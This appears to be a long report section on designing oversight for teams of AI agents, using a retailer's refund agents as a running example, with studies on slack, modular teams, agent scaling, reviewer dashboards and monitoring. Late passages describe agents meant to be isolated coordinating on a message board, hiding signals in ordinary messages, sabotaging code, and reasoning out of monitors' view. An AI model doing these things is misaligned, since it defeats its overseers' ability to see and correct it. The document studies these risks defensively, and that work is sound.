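Research on whole firms gives some reason to think that slack can survive competition. *Slack Resources and Firm Performance* (Daniel, Lohrke and colleagues, 2004) combined 80 samples from 66 studies and found that firms with more slack tended to perform better financially. This held for resources on hand, resources recoverable from overheads, and unused ability to borrow. However, success can also give firms more slack, so the link does not prove that slack caused the success. *Organizational slack* found a U-shaped relationship, where either more or less slack can be better, depending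 on the firm's circumstances.

*How Competitive Action Mediates the Resource Slack - Performance Relationship* (Carnes et al., 2018) found that slack improves performance partly through the competitive moves firms make with it. A company that uses its spare resources for such moves no longer has them for review. The financial studies are therefore weak evidence that spare reviewer time pays for itself or that managers will keep it for review.

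Growth is a more serious problem. If the load grows by 30% a year, a team at 80% utilization reaches 100% in about ten months. Naito calculates that at this rate, doubling capacity delays overload by only 2.6 years, and permanently cutting the load by 95% delays it by only 11.4 years. But Naito's argument concerns institutions that must accept submissions from anyone. The retailer decides how many agents it runs, so it can keep its slack by adding agents only when it has time to review their work.

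### Slack that nobody planned

As Galbraith argued, an organization that doesn't plan for slack gets it anyway. When humans review the work, the slack takes the form of a growing backlog, shallower reviews, or both.

Naito collects examples from institutions that receive growing amounts of AI-assisted work. In December 2025 the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times as many as the month before. Reviewers there must either take longer overall or spend less time on each application. In 2026 the preprint site arXiv limited the inflow instead, restricting each person to two submissions a month.

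Peer review shows signs of shallower checking. Naito cites an estimate that 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, were written entirely by AI. At two other computer-science conferences in 2025, about one in twenty accepted papers contained at least two references that were probably invented. Overload is one possible cause, but some reviewers may be careless even when they have plenty of time.

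Reviews can become shallower well before reviewers look fully occupied. In the example from Bartolucci and Vivo where a longer queue leads the reviewer to check fewer drafts, utilization rises only from 50% to 62%. A company that tracks only utilization could miss the change.

For payments and other actions that are hard to undo, a backlog is safer than hurried reviews, as long as the system holds each action until a reviewer decides. The retailer can still refuse a payment while it waits, but cannot easily recover it after a hurried approval. A manager who sees only the number of unfinished cases will prefer hurried reviews to a backlog.

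## Reducing the load with separate, self-contained units

Self-contained units prevent some of the questions agents would otherwise ask people, because agents that do not depend on each other have less to dispute and fewer changes to pass on. Slack gives people more time to answer the questions that agents do ask.

In one example, twelve refund agents serve four of the retailer's product lines: kitchenware, clothing, electronics and toys. Four agents read claims, four check for fraud and four make payments. Because the retailer has grouped them by skill, every claim passes through three groups. All the product lines share the fraud checkers and one refund budget. As in Galbraith's firm with shared specialists, somebody has to decide whose claims go first, and if toy refunds use up the budget, clothing refunds stop too. Both problems reach a supervisor, although neither is about whether a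 particular customer deserves a refund.

The retailer could instead form four teams, one per product line, each with a claim reader, a fraud checker and a payment agent. A designer would map which agents depend on which, cut or standardize the dependencies between teams, and give each team its own tools, data, permissions and accountable person.

### Mapping the dependencies

One task depends on another if a change in the second may require a change in the first. *The mirroring hypothesis* (Colfer and Baldwin, 2016) describes a grid that records these dependencies. Each task has a row and a column, and a mark means that the row's task depends on the column's. A second grid of the same shape shows who does each task and which of these people have a way to coordinate. If a mark appears only in the first grid, two people affect each other's work but have no channel for settling problems. If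 it appears only in the second, they maintain a link that the work does not need.

The same grids work for agents, and software can fill in much of them from its logs. However, message logs miss dependencies that come from shared resources. One payment agent may spend the budget that another needs without the two ever exchanging a message. The designer therefore has to list every budget, file, account and limit that more than one agent uses. Past escalations are also useful, since one caused by a conflict between two agents points to a dependency worth removing.

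### Keeping most interaction inside the teams

Herbert Simon called a system nearly decomposable if its parts interact mostly within units and only a little between them. *Modularity, near-decomposability and interdependence* contrasts this with full modularity, where units hardly depend on each other. Near-decomposability is the more realistic aim for a company whose teams share customers and a bank account.

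Dividing agents into separate teams reduces the number of possible pairs. A single group of n agents has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so twelve agents have 66, while four separate teams of three have only 12 in total. Growth is also easier to manage, because adding three agents as a fifth team creates three new pairs, while adding them to the single group of twelve creates 39.

If every pair were equally likely to produce a question for the supervisor, separate teams would prevent 82% of those questions. But some pairs interact constantly and others never do, so the designer has to put agents that interact often in the same team. The three skill groups contain 18 pairs, more than the 12 inside the product teams, yet they suit the work less well. Each claim goes from a reader to a fraud checker and then to a payment agent. At 4,000 claims a day, that makes 8,000 handoffs, all of which cross a boundary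 between skill groups but stay inside a product team. If 400 claims a day also require a question to another product team, perhaps because the customer bought both a toy and a toaster, 8,000 of 8,400 interactions, or 95%, stay inside a team.

Boundaries also limit how much work a problem can undo. Colfer and Baldwin recall Simon's parable of two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, who have to put down their work whenever someone interrupts them. Hora builds watches from subassemblies of about ten pieces and loses only the one in progress. Tempus has no subassemblies and has to start the whole watch again. With 1,000 parts per watch and a 1% chance of interruption at each step, Hora needs about 1,170 steps per watch on average and Tempus about 2.3 million. Similarly, if a reviewer finds a fault in the toy team's work, the other three teams can carry on.

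### Cutting and standardizing what is left

A designer can deal with a dependency between two agents by putting both in one team, giving each team its own copy of a shared resource, or setting a standard that both sides follow, but some dependencies have to stay.

| Dependency | What the retailer does | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| A fraud checker needs the claim reader's findings | Puts both agents in one team | The two still have to agree, but no other team waits for them |
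| All payment agents use one refund budget | Gives each team its own budget | One team can run out while another has money to spare |
| Every team reports payments to accounting | Fixes the format of the record | A change of format affects all the teams at once |
| A customer may receive at most $100 a month from all agents combined | Keeps one shared counter, which software enforces | Every team depends on that counter |
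| A fraudster sends one small claim to each team | Has a person or program compare claims across teams | Somebody has to review the matches |

A good standard lets each team keep its internal decisions private. Colfer and Baldwin trace this principle, known as information hiding, to the computer scientist David Parnas, who wanted to let programmers work in parallel without relying on each other's assumptions. The toy team can change how it scores fraud without telling the clothing team, as long as its payment records keep the agreed format.

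Existing systems can also become more separable. When volunteer developers found the code of the Mozilla web browser too complex to work on, a team at Netscape redesigned it to do the same things with fewer connections between its parts. Engineers can redesign agents' shared files and tools in the same way, but they have to understand why each dependency exists before they remove it.

### Giving each team an owner without splitting the reviewers

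A self-contained team doesn't have to ask another team for data or permission. The toy team therefore needs its own toy orders, return rules, refund budget and fraud checker. Copying a fraud-checking agent costs less than hiring another human specialist. The team's permissions should also be limited to toys. If its payment agent can refund only toy orders, a mistake or a malicious message in that team cannot drain the clothing budget.

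One named person should be accountable for the team's rules, budget and results. This person can judge a pattern across hundreds of refunds, which a reviewer who sees isolated cases cannot. But the accountable person does not need to review every case, because waits are much shorter when reviewers share a queue.

Suppose the retailer divides its 200 agents into ten teams of 20, and this removes 100 of the 600 cases they escalate each day. The ten reviewers' utilization falls from 80% to 67%. If they keep a shared queue, the average wait falls from 0.8 minutes to about 13 seconds. If each reviewer takes only one team's cases, the average wait rises to 8 minutes. Specializing might make the reviewers faster, but even if it cut the average review from 4 minutes to 3, the average wait would still be 3 minutes.

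The retailer can avoid most of this delay by keeping the agents separate but sharing reviewers among the teams. Routine cases go to whichever reviewer is free, and cases that would change a team's rules or need detailed product knowledge go to the accountable person. Reviewers need to know the rules of all the product lines, so the teams should keep those rules as similar as their products allow.

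The 100 avoided cases are an assumption. The retailer could check it by counting how many past escalations were about shared budgets, priorities or handoffs. Reorganizing cannot prevent escalations about whether a customer is lying, for example.

### When splitting a task among agents helps

The largest controlled comparison of ways to organize agents comes from Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. It covers 260 configurations, each a combination of a model, a set of tasks and one of five architectures:

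- a single agent that does the whole task;
- independent agents that work on the task separately, after which software joins their outputs without comparing them;
- a centralized team, in which an orchestrator assigns work to the agents and checks what comes back;
- a decentralized team, in which agents debate until they reach agreement;
- a hybrid, with both an orchestrator and direct messages between agents.

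Most teams had three working agents. Kim and colleagues gave every architecture the same prompts, tools and total computing budget, so that a team could not gain an advantage simply by doing more work. Each team member therefore had less computing available than an agent working alone.

Across the six sets of tasks, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents on average, but results ranged from 80.8% better to 70.0% worse. These are relative changes, so a rise in the success rate from 35% to 63% counts as about 80% better.

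| Task | Independent agents compared with a single agent | Centralized team compared with a single agent |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +80.8% |
| Research across many web pages | −35% | +0.2% |
| Office work such as email and calendars | −11% | −1.2% |
| Fixing faults in software | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Running commands on a computer | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −70.0% | −50.3% |

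The financial tasks were easy to divide. One agent could study news and regulation, another the company's official filings, and a third its operations, before the orchestrator combined their findings. A single agent had to study these topics one at a time and covered each in less depth.

In the Minecraft tasks, each step depended on the one before. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted the wall. A centralized team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory check to another and the crafting to a third, although every agent could already see the inventory. The messages between them used up computing that the task needed. Yet Kim and colleagues rated the two sets of tasks almost equally complex, at 0.407 for finance and 0.419 for Minecraft on a scale from 0 to 1. A designer should therefore consider how tightly the steps depend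 on each other, since difficulty alone may not show whether a task divides cleanly.

Coordination also took more reasoning as teams grew. A curve that Kim and colleagues fitted to their results implies about 24 turns of reasoning for a team of three and 212 for a team of twelve, about nine times as many for four times the agents. The figure for twelve is an extrapolation, since the largest team they tested had nine agents, but it is consistent with the growth in possible pairs of agents.

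### Reading the error figures

In the study, independent agents amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 in centralized teams, where the orchestrator could catch a mistake before it reached the final answer. The factor was 7.8 for debating teams and 5.1 for hybrids.

These figures are estimates, based on the text in the agents' logs, of how much extra work coordination failures caused. They do not mean that independent agents gave 17 times as many wrong answers. Over all the tasks, single agents failed 53.4% of the time and independent agents 63.0%, or about 1.2 times as often. Centralized teams, which had a central check, failed 53.7% of the time, roughly the same as single agents. When Kim and colleagues accounted for other features of the teams, error amplification had no statistically significant effect on success.

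Centralized teams also needed an average of 27.7 turns per task, compared with 7.2 for a single agent, and achieved about a third as many successes for the same amount of generated text. Because the checker was another agent, the study does not show how many errors a human supervisor would catch.

The poor results of the independent agents don't count against self-contained units in Galbraith's sense either, because those agents all worked on one shared task and nothing reconciled their answers. A self-contained refund team handles a whole claim by itself, and the clothing team's answer doesn't need to agree with the toy team's. The single agent is a better comparison in that respect, because it had everything it needed to finish the task. The Minecraft results are a reason not to split a chain of dependent steps between units.

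The study also measured whether agents completed tasks, but not how much human time they needed. A team of agents that succeeds more often could still escalate more cases or produce longer records for a person to read. To learn whether an architecture lowers the oversight load, a company would have to count escalations and time the reviews itself.

Kim and colleagues suggest as a rule of thumb that extra agents bring little or no benefit once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. They call this their most robust result, but the evidence for it is mixed. The statistical term for this pattern was no longer significant after they accounted for the similarity of results within each set of tasks. Debating teams also gained 5.6% on the office work, where single agents already succeeded 63% of the time.

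The models are old by the standards of late 2026. The main experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5 family, Google's Gemini 2.0 and 2.5, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 4.5. In a later check on web research with newer models, independent agents still did 22.2% worse than a single agent on GPT-5.2, but 11.1% better on Gemini 3.0 Pro and 5.9% better on Gemini 3.0 Flash. The formula that had correctly predicted the best architecture in 87% of the earlier held-out cases predicted the hybrid for all three models and was wrong each time. The finding about dependent steps has a clear explanation and may well hold for later models, but a company should not rely on the exact percentages.

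### How firms divide their work

Human organizations have much longer experience with such boundaries. According to the mirroring hypothesis, the links between people in an organization match the dependencies in the product they work on. For example, two engineers who design parts that must fit together will tend to share a team, an office or an employer. A company may arrange its teams to suit the product, or end up with a product that reflects its existing teams.

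Colfer and Baldwin reviewed 142 studies of this idea. Of the 50 that described how firms and industries were organized, 70% found clear mirroring, 22% found partial mirroring and 8% found none. This establishes that mirroring is common, but gives little evidence of whether it works.

Another 64 studies looked at firms' performance, and their results are more mixed. As the hypothesis predicts, mirrored organizations did well in 21 cases and unmirrored ones did badly in 10. But unmirrored organizations did well in 13 cases, and mirrored ones did badly in 6. (Some studies count more than once.) In 20 cases, firms did well with partial mirroring, dividing the work along the product's boundaries while keeping knowledge that reached beyond them. No study found a firm that tried partial mirroring and failed, but Colfer and Baldwin suspect this is because researchers like to study successful companies.

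Colfer and Baldwin argue that mirroring saves scarce attention by putting people in contact where problems are likely to arise. This explanation applies fairly well to agents, because attention is scarce for them and their supervisors too. Other reasons for keeping work inside one firm, such as the fear that a supplier will steal an idea, matter less when one company runs all the agents.

Open collaborative projects, mostly in software, are an exception. Of 18 studies of such projects, 10 found no mirroring. Volunteers with no formal link to one another could see the current code, change it, and reverse any change that caused trouble. Coding agents work in much the same conditions, so they may need fewer fixed boundaries than a car factory does. Refund agents have less of this freedom because payments are hard to reverse.

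### Separating too early

The ten unmirrored organizations that did badly shared a problem that Colfer and Baldwin call premature modularization. Each organization divided its work as though the parts were independent, then ran into dependencies it had not known about. People improvised because the organization had no regular way to deal with these dependencies.

Chrysler once gave a supplier detailed specifications for the Jeep Cherokee's windshield wipers and left it to design them alone. The supplier misunderstood some of the specifications, the design failed, and the two firms had to start again. On the next attempt, the engineers spoke by phone daily and met regularly, and the design succeeded. Written specifications were not enough the first time because neither side knew which details the other would read differently.

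MacDuffie (2013) argues that clean boundaries between modules often result from close joint work rather than precede it, because people have to work together on the whole product before they know which connections matter. In MacDuffie's comparison of two carmakers, cited by Colfer and Baldwin, Ford handed modules to suppliers quickly and failed, while Hyundai moved more slowly and seemed to be succeeding.

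Boeing's 787 airliner is a larger example. Boeing defined the main sections and the connections between them, left the detailed design to suppliers around the world, and planned to assemble the results. But it had chosen suppliers before the requirements were firm, so one supplier's change could force others to redesign their parts. By August 2009, supply-chain and design problems had contributed to a two-year delay, according to Design News' *What's Causing Huge Delays for the Boeing 787 Dreamliner?* (2009), and Boeing was buying a key supplier's South Carolina plant to regain control. That December, it also bought out its Italian partner in the venture that joined fuselage sections, according to SupplyChainBrain's *Boeing Buys Out Partner in Effort to Get 787 Parts* (2009).

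The University of Maryland's *Lessons from Boeing's 787 Dreamliner and 737 MAX* (2026) summarizes a recent study of the programme, which concludes that outsourcing on this scale made coordination more complex, gave suppliers room for opportunistic behaviour and strained Boeing's oversight of quality. The finding about opportunism applies poorly to agents that one company owns. The 787 was also a new kind of aircraft, made largely of composite materials, so its delays had several causes. The narrower lesson for agents is that a company may have to take work back if it fixes the boundaries between units before it understands how they depend on each other.

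The retailer can reduce this risk by moving one product line at a time, because it takes much less work to discover a badly drawn boundary with one team than with ten. It might set up the toy team first, run it for a month alongside the old skill groups, and record every question that passes between the toy team and the other groups. If toy claims keep leading to questions about electronics, perhaps because many toys contain batteries, the two lines may belong in one team.

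### Keeping someone who understands the whole

Work still needs coordination even when the boundaries between units are well chosen. In *Unpacking the Black Box of Modularity*, Brusoni and Prencipe (2001) studied aircraft engines and chemical plants, whose modules come from many firms. They found that a "systems integrator" still had to actively manage these firms and their work, and had to know about more technologies than it used in its own production.

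*Knowledge specialization, organizational coupling, and the boundaries of the firm* (Brusoni, Prencipe and Pavitt, 2001) uses the history of engine control systems to explain the need for this extra knowledge. Some technologies advance faster than others, and parts that used to work together unpredictably stop doing so. A companion paper, *Managing knowledge in loosely coupled networks* (Brusoni and Prencipe, 2001), proposes that an integrator should base how much it knows on how strongly the components depend on each other and how unevenly the knowledge behind them changes.

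The retailer's teams would score high on uneven change if it moved the toy team to a new model while the clothing team kept the old one. The two teams might then interpret the same return policy differently. Each accountable person would see a consistent team, and only someone who compared the teams would notice that customers were getting different answers. Similarly, if a fraudster filed one small claim with each team, each accountable person would see only one claim. A central fraud group might have caught the fraudster.

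Self-contained units therefore leave some oversight work that belongs to no single team. One or two people need to understand all the teams well enough to compare their decisions and approve changes to shared standards. They also need to see each team's work. *Managing a Global Partnership Model* (Kotha and Srikanth, 2013), a study of the 787 programme, treats the visibility of partners' activities and knowledge as a central part of integrating the work. If this cross-team oversight takes 300 minutes a day, it uses one reviewer's full capacity. In the example above, reorganizing removes 100 cases of 4 minutes each, so the net saving would be only 100 minutes.

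### Enforcing the separation

These calculations assume that the teams are actually separate. In July 2026, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other coordinated on a message board, as Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found for the evaluation organization METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

A group of 1,200 agents has 719,400 pairs that can interact if every agent can reach every other, and none if the agents are isolated. A company that assumes its agents are isolated when they can all reach each other will plan far too little oversight. It will also misread its own evidence, because agreement between teams that have copied each other is weak evidence.

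Each team needs its own passwords and storage, and software should block every connection that the team's work does not require. As with other prohibitions, an instruction such as "do not contact other teams" is not enough. The remaining shared systems need particular attention, because teams may be able to communicate through any place where one can write and another can read. A payment record with a few fixed fields can carry much less information than one with a free-text comment box, which is another reason to standardize what passes between teams. An auditor can also test the separation by placing a harmless, made-up order number in the toy team's data and checking whether it ever appears in the clothing team's logs.

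The retailer can impose these limits because it runs all the agents itself, an arrangement that Reid and colleagues call singular governance. If the electronics team starts using a manufacturer's agent, the retailer can still restrict that agent's access to the retailer's systems. But it cannot inspect or reconfigure the agent on its own authority, and has to rely on rules that both companies accept.

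## Raising capacity with information systems

With its agents in ten self-contained teams, the retailer still has 500 escalated cases a day. At 4 minutes each, they take 2,000 of the reviewers' 3,000 minutes. An information system helps reviewers decide each case faster, but doesn't change the number of cases. The retailer can use the saved time for harder cases or for overseeing more agents, as long as the faster reviews are as careful as the old ones.

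### Time spent finding and time spent judging

Reviewers spend part of every review noticing that a case needs attention, recalling the background and locating the evidence. They spend the rest deciding whether the evidence supports the agent's proposed action. Most tools shorten the first part but do little to help reviewers decide.

Suppose a reviewer spends an average of 2.5 minutes per case finding information and 1.5 minutes judging it. Software that halves the finding time cuts the total from 4 minutes to 2.75. With 30 agents, the reviewer's utilization falls from 67% to 46%. At the original 67%, the reviewer could oversee about 44 agents. Even if the software found everything instantly, the 1.5 minutes of judging would limit the reviewer to 80 agents at that utilization.

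Timing the two parts separately also helps a company spot hurried reviews. If the average review drops to one minute, a better screen probably doesn't fully explain the drop, because judging alone used to take longer than that.

| Tool | Work it saves the reviewer | Work that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Standard handoff record | Asking what the agents did and why they stopped | Deciding whether the record is correct |
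| Map of agent interaction | Tracing which agents affected a case | Deciding which of them went wrong |
| Searchable log | Paging through long records for one event | Knowing what to search for |
| Summary | Reading the full record | Noticing what the summary omits |
| Ranked alerts | Checking on every agent in turn | Judging each alert, and finding problems that trigger none |
| AI reviewer | Some of the judging itself | Checking the AI reviewer |

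A standard handoff record is a short form that an agent fills in when it passes work on. One developer interviewed by Long and colleagues starts each coding session with the specification, the prior state, the plan and the work already done. A refund agent's form could contain the customer's request, the rule that seems to apply, links to the evidence and the question the agent could not settle. Reviewers learn where to look on such a form. A missing tracking record leaves an empty field, whereas reviewers could easily overlook the omission in fluent prose.

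A map of agent interaction shows which agents exchanged messages or changed the same file or account. If four agents handled a faulty refund but only two used the tracking number, the reviewer can start with those two agents' records. The map covers only the channels the software records, so it would miss an unsanctioned message board. Reid and colleagues also warn that communication between agents may drift into forms people cannot read, and that agents may hide signals in ordinary-looking messages. The map would then show that two agents communicated, but the reviewer could not tell what about.

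People overseeing agents need to be able to search the logs because they are too long to read. Long and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that a single task for its coding agent produces about 12 actions and 3,200 words. An average adult, reading 238 words a minute, would need more than 13 minutes to read that. One developer they interviewed found long logs overwhelming and asked the agents for summaries instead. Another reported reading the summary files but not the code.

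An agent that misunderstood a case will probably misdescribe it too, so a summary should draw on the logged actions rather than the agent's own account. It should also link each statement to the original record.

### What a dashboard improved

Long and colleagues built a tool called ParallelPilot to help developers supervise several coding agents at once. Before the work starts, a planning screen shows which tasks depend on each other or change the same file. While the agents work, the tool keeps a raw record, a medium-length account of changes and decisions, and a one-line status for each agent. A dashboard shows the status lines and highlights any agent that has finished, asked a question, hit an error or stalled. A language model picks out the agents that may need attention, so the dashboard can miss some of them.

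In August 2026, 16 developers from one company tried ParallelPilot. All but one described themselves as beginners or only somewhat experienced at running agents in parallel. Each developer worked on two small software projects, one with ParallelPilot and one with GitHub Copilot alone. Long and colleagues varied the order of the tools and the project paired with each, so that neither practice nor an easier project would favour one tool. Each project had six tickets, or small programming tasks, and a 20-minute limit.

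| Average result | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tickets completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents in use at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Mental effort of tracking agents (1–7) | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Noticing when agents finished or needed help (1–7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Feeling in control (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Success at redirecting agents (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |

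Throughput rose by 63%, and developers supervised about one more agent at peak. Both gains were statistically significant, as were the improvements in tracking and noticing. The small rises in perceived control and in success at redirecting agents were not significant, though a study of 16 people could easily miss a modest improvement. Still, any gain in control was much smaller than the gain in noticing. When Long and colleagues asked which setup made the agents' output easier to verify, nine developers saw no difference, four chose ParallelPilot and three chose the ordinary tools.

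The developers' comments suggest that finding and judging are harder to separate than one would assume from the 2.5 and 1.5 minutes above. Without the dashboard, they had to work out what each agent was doing every time they returned to it, which was tedious but kept them familiar with the code. With the dashboard they did less of this, and one developer described "giving up my internal representation". Another noticed a tendency to keep moving forward and ask fewer follow-up questions. Some of the time a tool saves may therefore be time people would have spent learning what they need to judge the work.

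The 63% figure measures how fast developers finished tickets. Long and colleagues checked that the reported tickets matched real code changes, but neither setup required the developers to review that code, and the study did not measure how accurately they verified it. Verification is most of the job for the retailer's reviewers, so the retailer can't assume that a dashboard would let ten of them handle 63% more cases.

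The figure may be too low as a measure of throughput, though, because 14 of the 16 developers finished all six tickets with ParallelPilot and had no more to start. Six of the eight who used it first also said they applied what they had learned from it when they later worked without it, which would narrow the gap. The study tested the tool as a whole, so it cannot separate the dashboard's effect from the planning screen's.

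Long and colleagues conclude that such tools should let people get quickly from a status line to the evidence behind it, and that the amount of detail should depend on the task. On the retailer's screen, one click could open the customer's message and photographs. A three-line summary might be enough for a late parcel, but for a proposed accusation of fraud the screen should immediately show the full evidence.

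### When more reports leave less attention

Galbraith warns that more reports can overload the person who decides. A company can check for this by comparing the time a report takes to read with the time it saves. If a daily digest takes each of the ten reviewers 15 minutes to read, it uses 150 minutes a day. To break even, it has to shorten the average case by 18 seconds or prevent about 38 cases a day.

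Alerts can use up far more time, because serious errors are rare and even a good alarm flags many sound cases. Suppose the agents settle 10,000 cases a day on their own and make a serious error in 1% of them. An alarm that detects 80% of the errors and wrongly flags 5% of the sound cases produces 575 alerts, of which only 80 point to serious errors. At 4 minutes each, reviewing the alerts would take 2,300 minutes, but the reviewers have only 1,000 to spare.

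They can therefore check 250 of the 575 alerts. If the ranking is no better than chance, those 250 will include about 35 of the 80 real errors. If the ranking is good, those 250 may include most of the errors. Improving the ranking could help the retailer more than making the alarm more sensitive, which usually also produces more false alerts.

People may also dismiss an alert that is correct. Long and colleagues cite a study of more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to detect sabotage by a coding agent. Even when a monitor warned them, 56% accepted the malicious code, and some said they had not thought much about the alerts. An alert may work better if it shows the conflicting evidence. For example, "The agent recorded the parcel as lost, but the courier has a signature from Tuesday" gives the reviewer a specific discrepancy to check, which "high risk" does not.

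Galbraith also warned that formal reporting works badly for ambiguous matters. Suppose the handoff form has an "item defective" field that accepts only yes or no, and a customer complains that a toy's siren is frighteningly loud. The agent has to pick one, so the reviewer sees a settled fact instead of an open question. A third option, "unclear", would record the doubt. In such cases the reviewer needs the customer's own words and perhaps a conversation with the person accountable for toys.

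### Better answers for agents or easier questions for people

An information system can also serve the agents, so that they have fewer questions for reviewers. *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (Bloom, Garicano and colleagues, 2013) provides evidence on the difference this makes. It distinguishes information technology, which makes it easier for people to find an answer themselves, from communication technology, which makes it easier to ask someone else.

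Bloom and colleagues illustrate the contrast with nurses and ambassadors. Nurses with better diagnostic information can treat many complaints without a doctor. Ambassadors once made decisions about war and peace because asking their government took too long, but they lost much of that power when communication became faster.

The argument builds on Garicano's model of management by exception. A 2010 version of the paper works out how each technology changes the manager's span of control. Information technology reduces the share of problems that workers refer upward, so the span widens. Communication technology makes each question quicker to answer, but workers then ask more often and decide less for themselves, so the span can widen or narrow.

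To test this, Bloom and colleagues used telephone interviews with plant managers at about 950 manufacturing firms in the United States and seven European countries. They combined the answers with a commercial database of the technology those firms used between 2000 and 2006, and controlled for factors such as industry, country and firm size.

| Technology | How firms with it differed from firms without it |
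|---|---|
| Enterprise resource planning (ERP), which combines data on orders, stock, production and finance | Plant managers had more autonomy from headquarters, by 0.19 standard deviations |
| Computer-aided design and manufacturing (CAD/CAM), which helps workers design and make parts | Workers were 10 percentage points more likely to control the pace and division of their work, and plant managers had about 28% more people reporting directly to them |
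| Intranets, which connect a firm's sites | Plant managers had less autonomy, by 0.19 standard deviations, with no clear effect on workers' autonomy or the plant manager's span |

In the paper, a plant manager's autonomy covers investment, hiring, new products and marketing. One example shows how ERP can increase it. If a fire closes a supplier of filters, the plant manager can use ERP to look up the remaining stock, see which customers' orders are most urgent, reschedule production and find another supplier without asking headquarters.

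CAD/CAM was rare in the sample, so the estimate for the span is imprecise, and the data are compatible with an increase of anywhere from about 1% to 60%. The results are also correlations, and the firms that bought ERP may have differed from the rest in other ways.

Bloom and colleagues therefore also used a firm's distance from Walldorf, the German town where the ERP supplier SAP is based, because this distance should affect ERP adoption but not autonomy directly. Firms closer to Walldorf were more likely to have ERP. For intranets, they used differences between countries in the price of telecommunication lines. Both tests found effects in the same direction as the main results but at least nine times as large, and Bloom and colleagues concede that the tests were weaker than they would like. The evidence is therefore stronger for the direction of the effects than for their size.

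The workers in the study were people, but the reason for the effect may carry over to agents. For each type of case, the designer of the retailer's agents has to choose between giving them the knowledge to settle it and letting them ask. When asking is easy, the designer has less reason to write the missing rule. Agents also don't hold back questions for fear of looking incompetent. This is an inference, which a company can test by counting questions before and after it opens a new channel.

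In the model, the firm can hire more managers when workers ask more questions, but the retailer can't add to its ten reviewers. Two possible projects show the difference.

One system gives agents direct access to the courier's data and a searchable file of settled cases. If this answers 100 of the 500 questions they now escalate each day, the reviewers' utilization falls from 67% to 53%. Another system gives agents a chat window to the reviewers, which cuts the average case from 4 minutes to 3. If each agent then escalates 4 cases a day instead of 2.5, the reviewers have 800 cases a day and their utilization rises to 80%. The chat window reduces their load only if escalations stay below 667 a day, or about 3.3 per agent.

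More questions can still be an improvement if the agents used to guess. The retailer should therefore check which cases the new questions are about. If they are mostly doubtful fraud claims that agents once settled alone, the extra work already existed, but the reviewers didn't see it.

One hasty approval in a file of settled cases could become a precedent for 200 agents. The accountable person for each team should confirm a decision before it enters the file, and remove it when the return rules change.

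### AI reviewers and the errors they miss

An AI reviewer is the only tool in the table that can take over part of the judging. If it cleared 350 of the 500 daily cases, human reviewers would judge the other 150 and check a random 50 of the cleared ones. Their daily caseload would fall from 500 to 200, and their utilization from 67% to 27%.

If agents get 5% of the 500 daily cases wrong and the AI reviewer clears a fifth of those errors, 5 wrong decisions a day go out with the reviewer's approval. A daily sample of 50 of the 350 cleared cases would contain about 3.6 of these errors in a five-day week. If an update doubled the reviewer's miss rate, a week's samples would contain about 7, but chance could produce that difference. The retailer might need a month to be reasonably sure that the reviewer had become worse, and by then about 200 wrong decisions would have gone out. Testing the reviewer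 on cases with known errors can reveal such a change sooner.

A test can also make the AI reviewer look better than it is. Suppose the reviewer misses 20% of the errors that engineers invent for a test but 60% of those that the refund agents actually make, because the reviewer and the agents run on the same model and misread the same courier codes. Then 15 wrong decisions a day would get through instead of 5. To measure the real miss rate, the retailer could run the reviewer on refunds that later proved wrong, much as Anthropic tested its classifier on real cases in which agents had gone beyond their instructions.

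Liu's warning about pseudo-diversity applies here too, so the AI reviewer should run on a different model and have its own evidence. For example, it should get the tracking record directly from the courier rather than rely on the refund agent's description.

Reviewers, human or AI, may also learn less from an agent's written reasoning as models improve, because more of a model's thinking may happen without appearing in its text. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes this concern at Anthropic, whose interpretability team studies what happens inside models. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

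One response is to monitor a model's internal activity directly. Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that translate this activity into text, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A retailer that uses another company's model over the internet usually cannot see the model's internal activity, so it would depend on the supplier for such monitoring. In its own logs, the retailer should give priority to what agents did and what evidence they had, because that record remains useful even when the agents' explanations are incomplete.

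### Checking the checker

If a second AI reviewer checks the first, somebody still has to check the second. The chain of checks has to end in evidence that does not depend on a model's opinion, such as a bank record, a returned parcel or a careful review by a person with enough time. Even then, how much the checker can learn depends on what the company lets them see.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), for example, covers the company's monitoring of its own agents. It describes automated monitoring after agents have acted, along with classifiers and other measures that block actions. It includes evaluations of the monitoring and a discussion of its limitations. It also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. This review may find mistakes in the argument, but it cannot count as independent because the assessment is about Claude's own model family.

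*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, is an outside check on Anthropic's conclusion that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. The reviewers' best guess was that the conclusion was correct, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

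The METR reviewers thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because they had seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version.

The METR review was limited because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and could not inspect the monitors. They describe the review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could also veto publication or redact any part, though it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

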